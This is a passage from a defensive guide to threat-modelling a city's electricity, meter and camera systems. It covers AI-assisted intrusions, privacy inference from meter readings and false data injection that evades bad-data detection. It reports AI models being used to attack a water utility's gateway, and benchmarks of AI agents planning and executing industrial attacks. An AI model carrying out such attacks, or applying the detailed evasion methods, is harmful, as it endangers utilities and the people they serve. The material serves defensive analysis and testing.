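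The lack of reported attacks on machine learning systems is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Staff at the Polish heat plant mistook a stopped turbine for a contractor's error, and a forecast that is 6 MW too low attracts far less attention. Investigators there also lacked most of the logs. The training organisation SANS describes many industrial incidents in which nobody understood what was happening. Published lists of attacks are also incomplete. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) covers attacks with physical consequences, so it would omit a false forecast that only made the operator buy expensive power.

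Suppose, for illustration, that investigators recognise one case of model tampering in ten. If ten attacks had taken place, the chance that none came to light would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With fifty attacks, it would be about 0.5 per cent. On that assumption, the lack of reports makes dozens of attacks unlikely but is quite compatible with a handful. The real detection rate may well be lower, which would make the lack of reports even weaker evidence that attacks are rare.

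For now, model tampering belongs in the threat model as an undocumented threat, ranked below the routes that attackers are known to use. A utility that keeps each forecast with its inputs and the model's version would at least have records to examine if it suspected tampering.

### How AI changes the attacker's cost

The NSA and its partner agencies say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack tools for industrial equipment. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals. Attackers still exploit mostly the same weaknesses.

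An attacker's average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. Suppose an attempt on a small utility takes $20,000 of an expert's time and works once in 20 tries. Each success then costs $400,000 on average, more than a criminal could expect to gain from most small utilities. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500 at the same success rate, a success costs $10,000. If the utility then takes its controllers off the internet and requires a second proof of identity at login, and this reduces the attacker's success rate to one in 500, the cost per success rises to $250,000. These figures are invented, but they show why cheaper attacks put small operators at greater risk and why basic precautions still help.

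One test on real equipment suggests that an attempted attack can cost only hundreds of dollars. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt an existing attack on one PLC to another. The work took hours and ended up ruining the device, which would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to spy but might satisfy one who wanted to cause damage.

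AI has also helped in real intrusions, with mixed results. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, according to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026). One victim was the water utility in Monterrey. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the intruder was looking for data to steal until the network turned out to be connected to OT. Claude identified the industrial gateway as a valuable target and, when told to attack it, tried likely passwords. None worked, because the utility had chosen its passwords well. The case suggests that AI can lead data thieves to industrial equipment they would otherwise have ignored.

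In Poland, CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written much of the destructive script used against the manufacturing company. The script's method of overwriting files was apparently meant to save time but was slower than overwriting them completely.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers had used AI at every stage from reconnaissance to the final damage. The study was not specific to utilities, and Anthropic chose accounts it had detailed information about, so they may not be typical.

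In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of how well ten AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the models received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps to a set objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models had to construct a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of their attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent.

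The best non-American open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2 per cent. The higher figure may matter most to defenders, because no company can ban an attacker from a model running on the attacker's own computer.

Frenos sells simulated security tests for industrial systems, so it gains if operators take the threat seriously. It did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. A low score could mean that a model planned badly or that it refused. Above all, the test measured planning, not live attacks. In Monterrey, the plan was sound enough, but the passwords stopped it. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas argues that the results could also be too low, because the researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models.

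The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI agents attack physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. In the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant, eleven days passed between the first scan of the cellular network and the sabotage. In future, utilities may not have days to notice an intruder.

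More computing power also helps AI models carry out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which required a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that multiplying the computing power used in an attempt by a given factor improved performance by a similar amount each time, with no sign of levelling off. The newest model tested dates from February 2026, so current models can probably do more.

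### A threat model for the example city

The remote disconnect function stays at the top of the team's ranked entry points because an attacker needs only to misuse an account, and the attacker in Poland obtained several. The team originally gave the SCADA link to the substations a 1 for ease of access because it assumed an attacker would first have to enter the control-room network. In Poland, however, the attacker reached a plant's controllers from a wind farm. If the city's substations share a cellular network with outside sites, the link's score should rise to 2, level with the disconnect function.

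The table also includes insiders and suppliers, although there is no sign that either was involved in the incidents above. Both can begin an attack with legitimate access, which is also the concern about Slovakia's road cameras.

| Attacker | Goal | Required access | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked saboteurs, as in Poland | Disruption and destruction | A remote-access login, then days or months inside the network | Strong for method and effect, because CERT Polska examined the equipment; weaker for identity |
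| Iranian-affiliated groups, as in the United States | Disruption during a conflict | A controller reachable from the internet | Strong; seven US agencies describe the attacks and their effects on victims |
| Unknown attackers of the British plant, reportedly linked to Iran | Apparently disruption | Unknown | Moderate for the incident, which the government confirmed; weak for identity and method |
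| Groups that map industrial sites | Intelligence and preparation for conflict | Ability to read control programs, configuration and alarm files | Moderate; US agencies and Dragos report the activity but infer its purpose |
| Criminals and data thieves | Money, from stolen data or ransom | An office network, possibly with a link to OT | One documented attempt on OT here, in Monterrey, which failed; the thief's motive is unconfirmed |
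| Insiders and suppliers | Money, revenge or service to a state | An existing account or a software update | Plausible, but no case among these incidents |
| Anyone who tampers with a learned model | Wrong forecasts or harmful control decisions | Live inputs, the training archive or the model file | No reported case among these incidents |

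## Assessing what stolen data and models reveal

Several attackers in the threat model want information, either to sell or to prepare for sabotage. Stealing it doesn't interrupt the power or the traffic signals, so the damage depends on what the thief can learn. For each data store in the inventory, the security team should work out what a thief could learn from it and how long that information would stay useful. The example city holds household meter readings, vehicle and camera records, live grid measurements and engineering documents. The team should assess the city's learned models in the same way, because a model can retain traces of its training data.

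### What household readings reveal

A smart meter measures only a home's total consumption, but in 1992 George Hart described how to work out from that total what individual appliances draw, a technique known as non-intrusive load monitoring. If a home's consumption jumps from 200 to 3,200 watts for three minutes, the cause is probably a kettle, because few other appliances fit that pattern. Software compares the size, length and time of each jump with the patterns of known appliances until it has accounted for most of the total.

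Longer intervals blur the pattern. The kettle uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so it raises one 15-minute reading from 0.05 to 0.20 kWh, as would a 600-watt heater running for the full 15 minutes. A 7-kilowatt car charger is much harder to hide because it adds 1.75 kWh to every reading for hours.

In *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023), Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues tested 11 detection methods on five sets of real meter data. A perfect score was 1, and guessing would score roughly 0.5 or less. With half-hourly readings, the methods averaged about 0.45 for kettles, no better than guessing. The best method reached 0.84 for water heaters in one French dataset, and another reached 0.73 for electric cars. Going from one-minute to half-hourly readings lowered the score by almost 0.1 on average.

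An outsider who already knows something about a home may estimate its appliance use much more accurately. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) divided households' half-hourly consumption among nine categories, such as cooking and car charging. In one Irish home, estimates from the readings alone were wrong by an average of 18 percentage points per category. Using only a short questionnaire about the home reduced the error to 3.3 points, and using both reduced it to 3.2. However, the errors for that home were measured against estimates from the energy supplier's app. In a British home with separate meters on its appliances, the questionnaire helped much less, lowering the error from 8.7 to 7.4 points.

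The same system flagged car charging at 283 of 2,968 Irish meters, but nobody could check which of those homes had a car to charge. Half-hourly readings therefore seem to expose a home's largest loads fairly well, but how much finer detail someone can get from them depends on what that person already knows about the household. A landlord or former partner may know most of the answers to the questionnaire, while a stranger with a stolen file knows little.

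Working out whether anybody is home doesn't require identifying appliances. An empty home uses little electricity beyond its fridge and devices on standby, so an evening with no rise in consumption suggests that the residents are away. Timed equipment complicates this, since a water heater may run every night in an empty house. *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023) describes a method for half-hourly French data that looks for changes in the level of use and spikes that recur at regular intervals. The method gave encouraging results on simulated and real consumption data. *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data* (2023) attempts the same with hourly data from five Swiss homes, too few to predict how well it would work across a city.

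Readings also reveal lasting facts about a household. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, tried to infer eight traits of 1,208 Austrian households from a single week of readings, including home ownership and whether more than two people lived there. Accuracy fell as the intervals between readings grew longer, but it was stable from 15 minutes to one hour and from one day to seven days. Coarse readings were enough to infer the size of a home, but detecting the use of a swimming pool required fine ones. If the example city switched from 15-minute to hourly readings, it would hide more kettle use but do little to protect these traits.

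Removing names from the file doesn't solve the problem either. *Unique in the Smart Grid*, an analysis of 2.5 million half-hourly series, found that five consecutive readings were enough to single out more than 90 per cent of households on average. Someone with two and a half hours of a neighbour's readings, perhaps from a screenshot, could usually find that neighbour's whole record in the "anonymous" file. Rounding to the nearest 100 watts helped, but seven readings still identified over 40 per cent of households. The example city has far fewer households than the dataset, so its households would probably be easier to single out.

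### A dispute over police access

Meter data can do harm without any intrusion, because the utility itself can search them. For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California searched its customers' data to help police find cannabis growers. According to EFF, a digital rights group that represents the petitioners in a lawsuit against the programme, police asked SMUD several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers. SMUD looked for high monthly use and certain patterns in the hourly data, and gave police more than 33,000 tips.

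The lawsuit began in September 2022. A county court later ruled that the programme violated a state law on the confidentiality of customers' electricity data. SMUD argued in effect that it was helping with investigations, but the court held that regular requests for everyone's data in whole zip codes, without any report of a crime, did not count as an ongoing investigation. The court dismissed a separate claim that the searches violated the California constitution. Because the ruling rests on a state statute, utilities elsewhere may face different rules.

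EFF also reports that Sacramento fined property owners nearly $100 million in about two years, more than 85 per cent of it from owners of Asian descent. It says an SMUD analyst avoided searching homes in a mostly white neighbourhood and a police official removed non-Asian names from one list. These details come from one side of the case, but the ruling establishes that a utility used hourly readings to select homes for police attention.

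Based on this case, the example city's inventory should also include the tool that lets staff search all customers at once. An attacker with a stolen staff account could run the same search. The utility should require a named legal basis for each search, limit the search to particular addresses and keep a log that the searching department can't edit.

### Vehicle and camera records

A single sighting of a car at a junction reveals little, but a year of sightings can reveal where the driver lives and works, which days they keep to a routine, and who regularly travels with them. Records from many cameras are especially sensitive because software can link them by number plate or face.

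The best-known reported case comes from Tehran. On 2 March 2026, two days after an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier. The newspaper's two sources, described as "familiar with the matter" (The News, 2026), said the cameras' images were encrypted and sent to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. Calcalist, citing the same report, writes that one camera near Khamenei's compound showed where bodyguards and drivers parked, when they arrived and whom they escorted. Algorithms turned such details into profiles that included the guards' addresses and work schedules.

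Lawfare relays the newspaper's account that intelligence officers used both the cameras and mobile phone networks to confirm that a meeting at the compound was going ahead. Berman reports in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that the CIA also had human intelligence on Khamenei.

*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (NPR, 2026) separately cites a senior Israeli defence official, speaking anonymously, who said the hacked cameras had helped Israel locate Khamenei. NPR has not confirmed the Financial Times report of how Israel combined the footage with other data. The evidence that Israel used the cameras is reasonably good, but the account of the guards' profiles depends on the newspaper's sources.

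Keeping the video inside the camera unit, as the example city does, protects the public if somebody steals the city's database. It offers less protection if an intruder breaks into the camera's software, because they could copy the live images before the unit discards them. A tester should therefore check whether anyone can turn on video remotely, including through the calibration settings engineers use.

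### Grid measurements and engineering documents

Live measurements show how heavily each line is loaded and which equipment is out of service, but much of this information loses its value within hours. A stored history stays useful for longer because it shows which lines are close to their limits on cold evenings. It can also expose a customer's activity. If a factory is the only user of a cable, the cable's load reveals when the factory runs its night shift.

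Engineering documents show what the measurements refer to. A network diagram may show which breaker feeds a hospital, and a settings file may show how much current will trip it. A one-way link for sending data out of the control network would keep commands from coming back but would not keep the data secret once they had arrived.

An adversary gains most by combining the network diagram with live readings. The diagram shows where a fault would affect many customers, and the readings show when the network has the least spare capacity. The security team should therefore check which data stores someone could open with one stolen account, as well as what each store contains.

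| Data | What an adversary learns | How long it stays useful | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household readings | Large appliances, absences, size of home | Months or years | Strong for Sacramento, where a court ruled on the searches |
| Vehicle and camera records | Routines, workplaces, companions | Hours for a live location; months for routines | Moderate for Tehran, where the sources are anonymous |
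| Live grid measurements | Heavily loaded lines, equipment out of service | Hours; years for a stored history | Intruders have mapped control loops, but their purpose is inferred |
| Engineering documents | Layout, protection settings, connections | Years | Intruders have copied control programs and alarm files |

### How a model reveals its training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. It works because models tend to make smaller errors on their training data than on similar data they were not trained on. The attacker needs the person's records and a way to get the model's forecasts. A black-box attacker, who can query the model but doesn't know its internals, can therefore carry out the attack.

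The attacker first trains substitute models, some with the target's records and some without. Suppose the forecasting error for that customer averages 7 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each. If the real model's error is 7.5 per cent, the attacker compares how likely that error would be in each case. With bell-shaped distributions, the ratio is

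exp(−0.5² / 2) ÷ exp(−2.5² / 2) = e³ ≈ 20.

The observed error is about 20 times as likely if the model was trained on the customer's data as if it was not. Evidence from many forecasts can strengthen the conclusion further.

Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tried several such attacks on models that forecast electricity use. They trained each model on 20 Portuguese customers and used 20 others as outsiders. The more accurate of their two types of forecaster was off by an average of 7.3 per cent of the load for customers in the training data and 10.2 per cent for the outsiders. The strongest attacker could build substitute models from the same 40 customers' data, and on average identified 73 per cent of the training customers without wrongly naming an outsider. An attacker who had to use other customers' data to build the substitutes identified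 at most 13 per cent.

These results do not apply directly to homes. The researchers call the customers households, but they kept only those that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, about 20 times what a home in the example city draws at peak demand. Each run also included only 20 outsiders, so the real error rate could be several per cent even if the attack made no mistakes on them. Attacks became less successful as the researchers added more customers to the training data, so a model trained on many thousands of homes would probably reveal less about each.

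Testing only single records would have missed much of the risk. Johansson and colleagues' best attack on the same forecaster recognised less than 7 per cent of the training records when they allowed one false alarm per thousand records from outside the training data. Combining a customer's records made it much easier to identify customers in the training data. On brain recordings, some of the attacks identified every person in the training data, but brain signals are more distinctive than electricity use.

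What an attacker gains by finding out that a customer was in a model's training data depends on who else is in it. The example city's demand forecaster is trained on totals that include everyone, so an attacker learns nothing from finding out that a household was included. If the utility trained a separate model on customers who depend on medical equipment at home, inclusion would reveal that dependence. A security team can test such a model before release by giving a tester the records of customers who were in the training data and of others who were not, and measuring how often the tester can tell them apart.

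An attacker can go further and try to reconstruct the training data. Researchers have extracted passages of training text from large language models, but this doesn't show that anyone could extract a household's readings from a demand forecast. Models that fill gaps in meter records deserve particular attention, because their normal output is a plausible set of missing readings. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) examines membership inference and the leakage of personal attributes from gap-filling models.

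A convincing reconstruction of a household's data does not prove leakage, because a good model can predict that a family uses more power at dinner time without having been trained on that family's data. The tester should compare the result with that of a second model trained without the household. If both reproduce the household's evening use equally well, the first model has learned only typical evening use. Training updates shared between organisations can also leak data, but that risk belongs with the later checks on training data.

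### Copying a model by repeated queries

An attacker who can query a model may be able to copy it without stealing the file. For the simple forecaster, a + b × (15 − temperature), two queries are enough. At 15 °C it returns 130 MW, which is a. At 0 °C it returns 250 MW, so b is (250 − 130) / 15 = 8. A real forecaster has many more parameters, so the attacker would collect thousands of queries and their outputs and train a substitute on them.

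An attacker who has copied a model by querying it can test changes to the input data on the copy in private, and changes that fool the copy may also fool the original. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an experiment on power consumption data in which false inputs designed for one kind of neural network also misled two other kinds. This is evidence that such changes can carry over between energy models. The best-known demonstrations of copying a model through queries come from other fields, such as image recognition.

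The number of queries an outsider can make is therefore worth recording in the inventory. A forecasting model that publishes one figure an hour provides 24 answers a day, all for weather that really occurred. An open interface that accepts any temperature could answer thousands of queries of an attacker's choosing in minutes. Limiting queries and rounding the answers slow copying, although an attacker with several accounts may get around per-account limits.

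### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

The utility should first determine what data each use requires, because data it never collects can't leak. A fixed-price bill requires one total per month. The demand forecaster needs city-wide totals every 15 minutes, but not each home's usage. The utility could keep those totals for several winters and delete most household readings after 30 days, once it has checked the bills. Someone who copied the archive would then get about 288 million household readings, instead of 3.5 billion for each year of storage.

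Shorter retention limits what a thief can take in one visit. It helps much less against an intruder who keeps access, as reportedly happened for years in Tehran, because that intruder can save new data as it arrives.

Another method is microaggregation, in which the utility groups homes with similar consumption and replaces each home's readings with the group's average before sharing the data. Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Inferring the Hidden*, using London data and groups of 5 to 200 homes. For the smaller groups, their attack matched homes to the right group up to 80 times as often as guessing would. That can still be a low success rate. With 1,000 groups, for example, guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time and the attack at most 8 per cent. Day-ahead forecasts for individual homes lost at most 14 per cent of their accuracy, so a utility can often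 use the larger, safer groups.

Subtracting one published total from another can reveal a single home's reading, even when the totals cover large groups. If the utility publishes the total for 1,000 homes and later the total for 999 of them over the same hour, the difference is the remaining home's reading.

### Adding noise to published totals

Differential privacy prevents exact subtraction by adding random noise, and it puts a number on the remaining risk. A calculation satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if adding or removing any one home changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^ε:

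P(result with the home) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the home),

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

Suppose the example city publishes the hourly consumption of a neighbourhood. The utility first caps each home's contribution at 10 kWh, so a home that used 12 counts as 10. Adding or removing one home can now change the total by at most 10 kWh. The utility then adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative and is rarely very large. The noise needs a scale of

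cap / ε = 10 kWh / 1 = 10 kWh,

which gives a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 kWh.

An adversary knows what every other home used that hour and wants to know whether a certain home used 10 kWh or nothing. The true total is therefore either 1,000 or 990 kWh. If the published figure is 1,005, it is e^(−0.5) / e^(−1.5) = e, or about 2.7, times as likely if the home used 10 kWh as if it used nothing. An adversary who first thought both equally likely would now be 73 per cent sure that the home used 10 kWh. At ε = 1, an adversary can learn no more than this about such a question from a single release.

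The noise has to hide one home's use, so it is the same size however many homes are in the group. It therefore reduces accuracy more for small groups. For 1,000 homes using 1,000 kWh, the standard deviation of the noise is 1.4 per cent of the total, which most planners could accept. For 20 homes using 20 kWh, it is 71 per cent, which makes the figure nearly useless.

Privacy losses add up when the utility publishes a total every hour. After 24 releases at ε = 1, the guarantee for a home's whole day is ε = 24, which means the published totals could be up to e^24, or about 26 billion, times as likely with the home's data as without it. This bound rules out almost nothing, but it describes the worst case, a home that reaches the cap in every hour. A home that uses a steady 1 kWh shifts each total by only a tenth as much, so its loss over the day is at most 2.4, which lowers the factor to about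 11. Heavy users, such as homes with electric heating, therefore get the weakest protection.

To keep the whole day at ε = 1, the utility could give each hour 1/24 of the allowance. The noise would then need a scale of 240 kWh, giving a standard deviation of about 339 kWh. That is 34 per cent of the neighbourhood's hourly total, but only 0.3 per cent of a total of 100,000 kWh for all 100,000 homes. Alternatively, the utility could publish a single daily figure. With a cap of 50 kWh per home per day, the standard deviation would be 71 kWh, or 0.3 per cent of the neighbourhood's daily 24,000 kWh. A utility that publishes every day also needs an allowance for the month or year, because privacy losses add up across days.

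So far the example has assumed that residents trust the utility with their exact readings. *Efficient Data Aggregation in Smart Grids* presents a scheme in which each meter alters its own data before sending them, so the utility never receives the originals. This approach usually loses much more accuracy. If each of the 1,000 homes added its own Laplace noise of scale 10 kWh, the errors would partly cancel, but the error in the total would still have a standard deviation of about 447 kWh, or 45 per cent of the total.

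A home battery can hide which appliances are in use without falsifying meter readings. Zhang and Mustafa trained a controller to charge and discharge a battery in patterns that imitate appliances, so the meter correctly records a misleading total. In simulations with recorded data from two sets of homes, an 8 kWh battery cut detection scores by about 80 per cent across six inference methods, compared with only 33 per cent for a 2 kWh battery. The researchers did not test adaptive attackers, who design their method around a defence they know about, for example by retraining the detector on readings from homes with the same battery controller.

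A developer can also use noise to protect a model during training, by limiting how far each record can change the parameters and adding noise to every update. When Johansson and colleagues did this with an electricity forecaster, their best attack recognised 3.3 per cent of training records, down from 7.1 per cent, at one false alarm per thousand, but the model's forecasting error rose by about a fifth. They tested this protection only against attacks on single records, although attacks on a customer's combined records had been far more successful. A utility that relies on the method should therefore run the customer-level attack on its own model before giving outsiders access.

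## Testing whether false measurements can mislead grid operators

An intruder who can read a grid's live measurements may also be able to change them. False data injection means altering measurements to mislead operators or software about the state of the physical system. Control rooms already check incoming readings for errors, but engineers designed that check to find faulty meters, and an attacker can choose errors that faulty meters would almost never produce by chance.

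### How a control room checks its readings

State estimation turns the control room's noisy power readings into an estimate of the voltage at every bus, a point where lines meet, usually in a substation. Each voltage has a size and a phase angle, which describes the timing of its wave relative to the wave at a chosen reference bus. In the simplest model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends:

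z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Engineers call this the DC model because its equations resemble those for direct current, although the grid carries alternating current.

The software picks the estimate x̂ that minimises the sum of squared gaps between the readings and the model's predictions, giving less weight to less accurate meters. The remaining gaps, z − Hx̂, are the residual. Bad-data detection adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of its meter's error, and raises an alarm if the total, J, exceeds a threshold. This works only if there are more meters than unknowns, because otherwise the model could fit any readings perfectly.

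Suppose the example city has three buses. Bus 1 connects it to the national grid and serves as the reference, so θ1 = 0. Buses 2 and 3 each supply one district. In units of 100 MW, the three metered flows are

- bus 1 to bus 2: 10(θ1 − θ2)
- bus 1 to bus 3: 10(θ1 − θ3)
- bus 2 to bus 3: 10(θ2 − θ3).

At the evening peak, θ2 is −0.12 radians and θ3 is −0.13, so the true flows are 120, 130 and 10 MW. The first district uses 110 MW and the second 140 MW, for a city total of 250 MW.

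The first and third flows must add up to the second, because the angle differences do. If the meters read 121, 129 and 10 MW, the sum is 2 MW too high. With three equally accurate meters, the best fit changes each reading by a third of that, to about 120.3, 129.7 and 9.3. If the typical meter error (the standard deviation) is 1 MW, then J = 3 × (2/3)² = 1.33. Because there is one more meter than there are unknowns, a threshold of 3.84 gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of scans without tampering, so these readings pass.

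### Errors that agree with each other

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some errors pass this check however large they are. The attacker picks any list of changes to the angles, c, and adds the errors a = Hc to the readings. The best-fit formula is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W holds the weights of the meters. Replacing z with z + Hc gives x̂ + c, so the estimate shifts by exactly c. The new residual is

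(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old residual. J does not change, so if the honest readings would have passed, the false ones pass too.

In the example city, if θ2 shifts by 0.01 and θ3 stays the same, the three flow equations give changes of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, or −10, 0 and +10 MW. The table compares these with a crude change to the first meter alone.

| Readings | Bus 1 to 2 (MW) | Bus 1 to 3 (MW) | Bus 2 to 3 (MW) | J | Alarm? |
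|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 121 | 129 | 10 | 1.33 | No |
| First meter altered | 111 | 129 | 10 | 21.3 | Yes |
| First and third meters altered together | 111 | 129 | 20 | 1.33 | No |

After the coordinated change, the estimated demand is 20 MW too low in the first district and 10 MW too high in the second. The false readings look right because accurate meters would show the same values if demand in the two districts matched the estimates.

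### What the attacker has to reach and know

According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), an attacker who knows H and controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find an undetectable change, where m is the number of meters and n is the number of unknowns. That is two of the three meters in the example, and more than 800 of the 1,122 meters in a simulated 300-bus network. But a well-chosen set can be far smaller, because shifting the angle at one bus affects only the readings at that bus and its neighbours. Liu, Ning and Reiter found that ten meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one angle in that network.

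An attacker can sometimes succeed by entering even fewer places. *Co-simulation for Cyber Security Analysis* (2017) identifies three points where an attacker could alter readings: the remote terminal units in substations, the communication network and the SCADA master in the control centre. A remote terminal unit usually collects all the readings from its substation, and the readings from every substation pass through the SCADA master. Some common industrial protocols also lacked adequate security features when they were published.

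The attacker also needs H, or a good approximation to it. Suppose an attacker thinks that the coefficient of the line between buses 2 and 3 is 8 instead of 10. The attacker would change the third meter's reading by 8 MW instead of 10, leaving a 2 MW inconsistency that meter noise would usually hide. An attack five times as large would leave a 10 MW inconsistency and almost certainly trigger an alarm. An attacker with poor information can therefore still cause small errors. *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Pan, Teixeira and colleagues, 2017) compares attackers with limited knowledge and attackers with limited resources, and likewise finds that knowledge of the grid model matters a great deal.

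Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged that their attack is demanding, because the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to obtain, and must also manipulate meters or their data. No published account of the incidents described earlier mentions coordinated false readings designed to pass bad-data detection. The attackers in the United States falsified values on operators' screens, which takes much less knowledge of the grid.

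### The equations used in practice

Real control rooms commonly use a nonlinear model, z = h(x) + e, which includes both the size and angle of each voltage. Its equations multiply voltages together and contain sines and cosines of angle differences. No formula gives the best fit directly, so the software starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it until it barely changes.

An undetectable change now has to equal h(x + c) − h(x), which depends on the state of the grid at that moment. An attacker who uses the simpler linear model gets this change slightly wrong. If the first flow is really 10 sin(θ1 − θ2), with voltages fixed and losses ignored, the example shift requires a change of 9.93 MW instead of 10. Meter noise of 1 MW easily hides the difference, but the error grows with the size of the shift.

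In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested whether false measurements could mislead real control-room software connected to a simulated network of 14 substations. They tried to falsify the flow on one line, nominally 260 MW. When they altered only that reading, the software accepted errors of up to 20 MW and rejected those above 30 MW. They then altered seven readings from five substations together, using a linear model to calculate the changes. The software accepted errors of up to 150 MW without a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW, its calculation failed to reach an answer, which would itself alert staff.

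The false readings also led to more warnings from the software, which checks what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. The warnings rose from 2 to 27 when the error reached 150 MW. An operator might respond by changing the dispatch, which could be what the attacker wants, or might start to doubt the data. The experiment showed that real software would accept the readings but did not show that anyone could deliver them, because the researchers edited the software's database directly. They pointed out that an attacker with that much access could probably do worse things.

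More recent work suggests that attackers may not need to know the grid model in full. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) treat the readings allowed by the laws of physics as points on a curved surface, in a space with one dimension per meter. If all meters are equally accurate, J is the squared distance between the actual readings and this surface, so moving the readings along the surface does not raise J. In simulations on networks of 14 to 200 buses, they produced such readings from past measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations, without the grid's own model. A stolen archive of grid measurements could therefore partly replace a stolen network model. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) expect attacks based on past data to work less well when the attacker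 has few samples, can reach only some of the meters or relies on data that no longer match the grid.

### Would a wrong estimate overload a line?

A false estimate causes physical damage only if someone or something acts on it. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015), Liang, Sankar and Kosut reported simulations in which moderate false shifts in demand led the operator's software to overload transmission lines. Chu, Zhang and colleagues, including Sankar and Kosut, greatly narrowed that conclusion in 2020. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, they argue that many earlier studies used too simple a model of how control rooms respond.

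Large grids typically follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits if any one component fails. In the three-bus city, a failure of the line from bus 1 to bus 2 would send all 250 MW over the line from bus 1 to bus 3. That line must therefore be able to carry 250 MW, at least briefly, although it normally carries 130 MW. An error of 10 or 20 MW in the estimated demand would leave its normal load well below 250 MW.

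Chu and colleagues tested the argument on a synthetic model of the Texas grid with 2,000 buses. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the software that simulates failures and chooses the cheapest safe generation. Even when the attacker could falsify demand at each bus by up to 90 per cent, attacks on the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers caused no overload while all equipment was working. When the researchers looked for overloads after an equipment failure, attacks succeeded on 8 of 25 targets. Those overloads were mostly below 10 per cent, and an overload that small takes time to trip a line.

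The attacks also required extensive access. One involved the measurements at more than 800 buses, which the researchers estimated was almost half the system. The attacker would also have to cause the further failure or wait for one, and an attacker who could disconnect lines at will would have little need for false data. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021), also from Arizona State University, reached a similar result using software that imitates a complete control room.

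Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), who design attacks, make related criticisms in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*. They say that many earlier studies assume a sensor at every bus, and that some let the attacker alter every sensor's readings. They add that most studies report how often an attack escapes detection but not how it affects the grid.

The critics' case is strong for large transmission grids that keep to the N-1 rule. But no line or transformer in the synthetic Texas grid carried more than 90 per cent of its rating before the attacks, and a grid that runs closer to its limits would be easier to overload. The attacks also removed the grid's protection against a single failure without the operator knowing. In one simulation, the control-room software showed no problem, although one failure would have pushed the target line to 112 per cent of its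 emergency limit. A storm could cause that failure. The tests also looked only for overloads, so they don't rule out attacks that make the operator buy expensive power. On this evidence, false data could raise costs or reduce safety margins, but is unlikely to black out a well-run transmission grid by itself.

For a utility, the dispute determines what a test should measure. A tester who only checks whether false readings pass bad-data detection already knows the answer from the mathematics. A more useful test has four steps:

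1. Copy the estimation software, the network model and readings from several quiet and busy days to an isolated computer.
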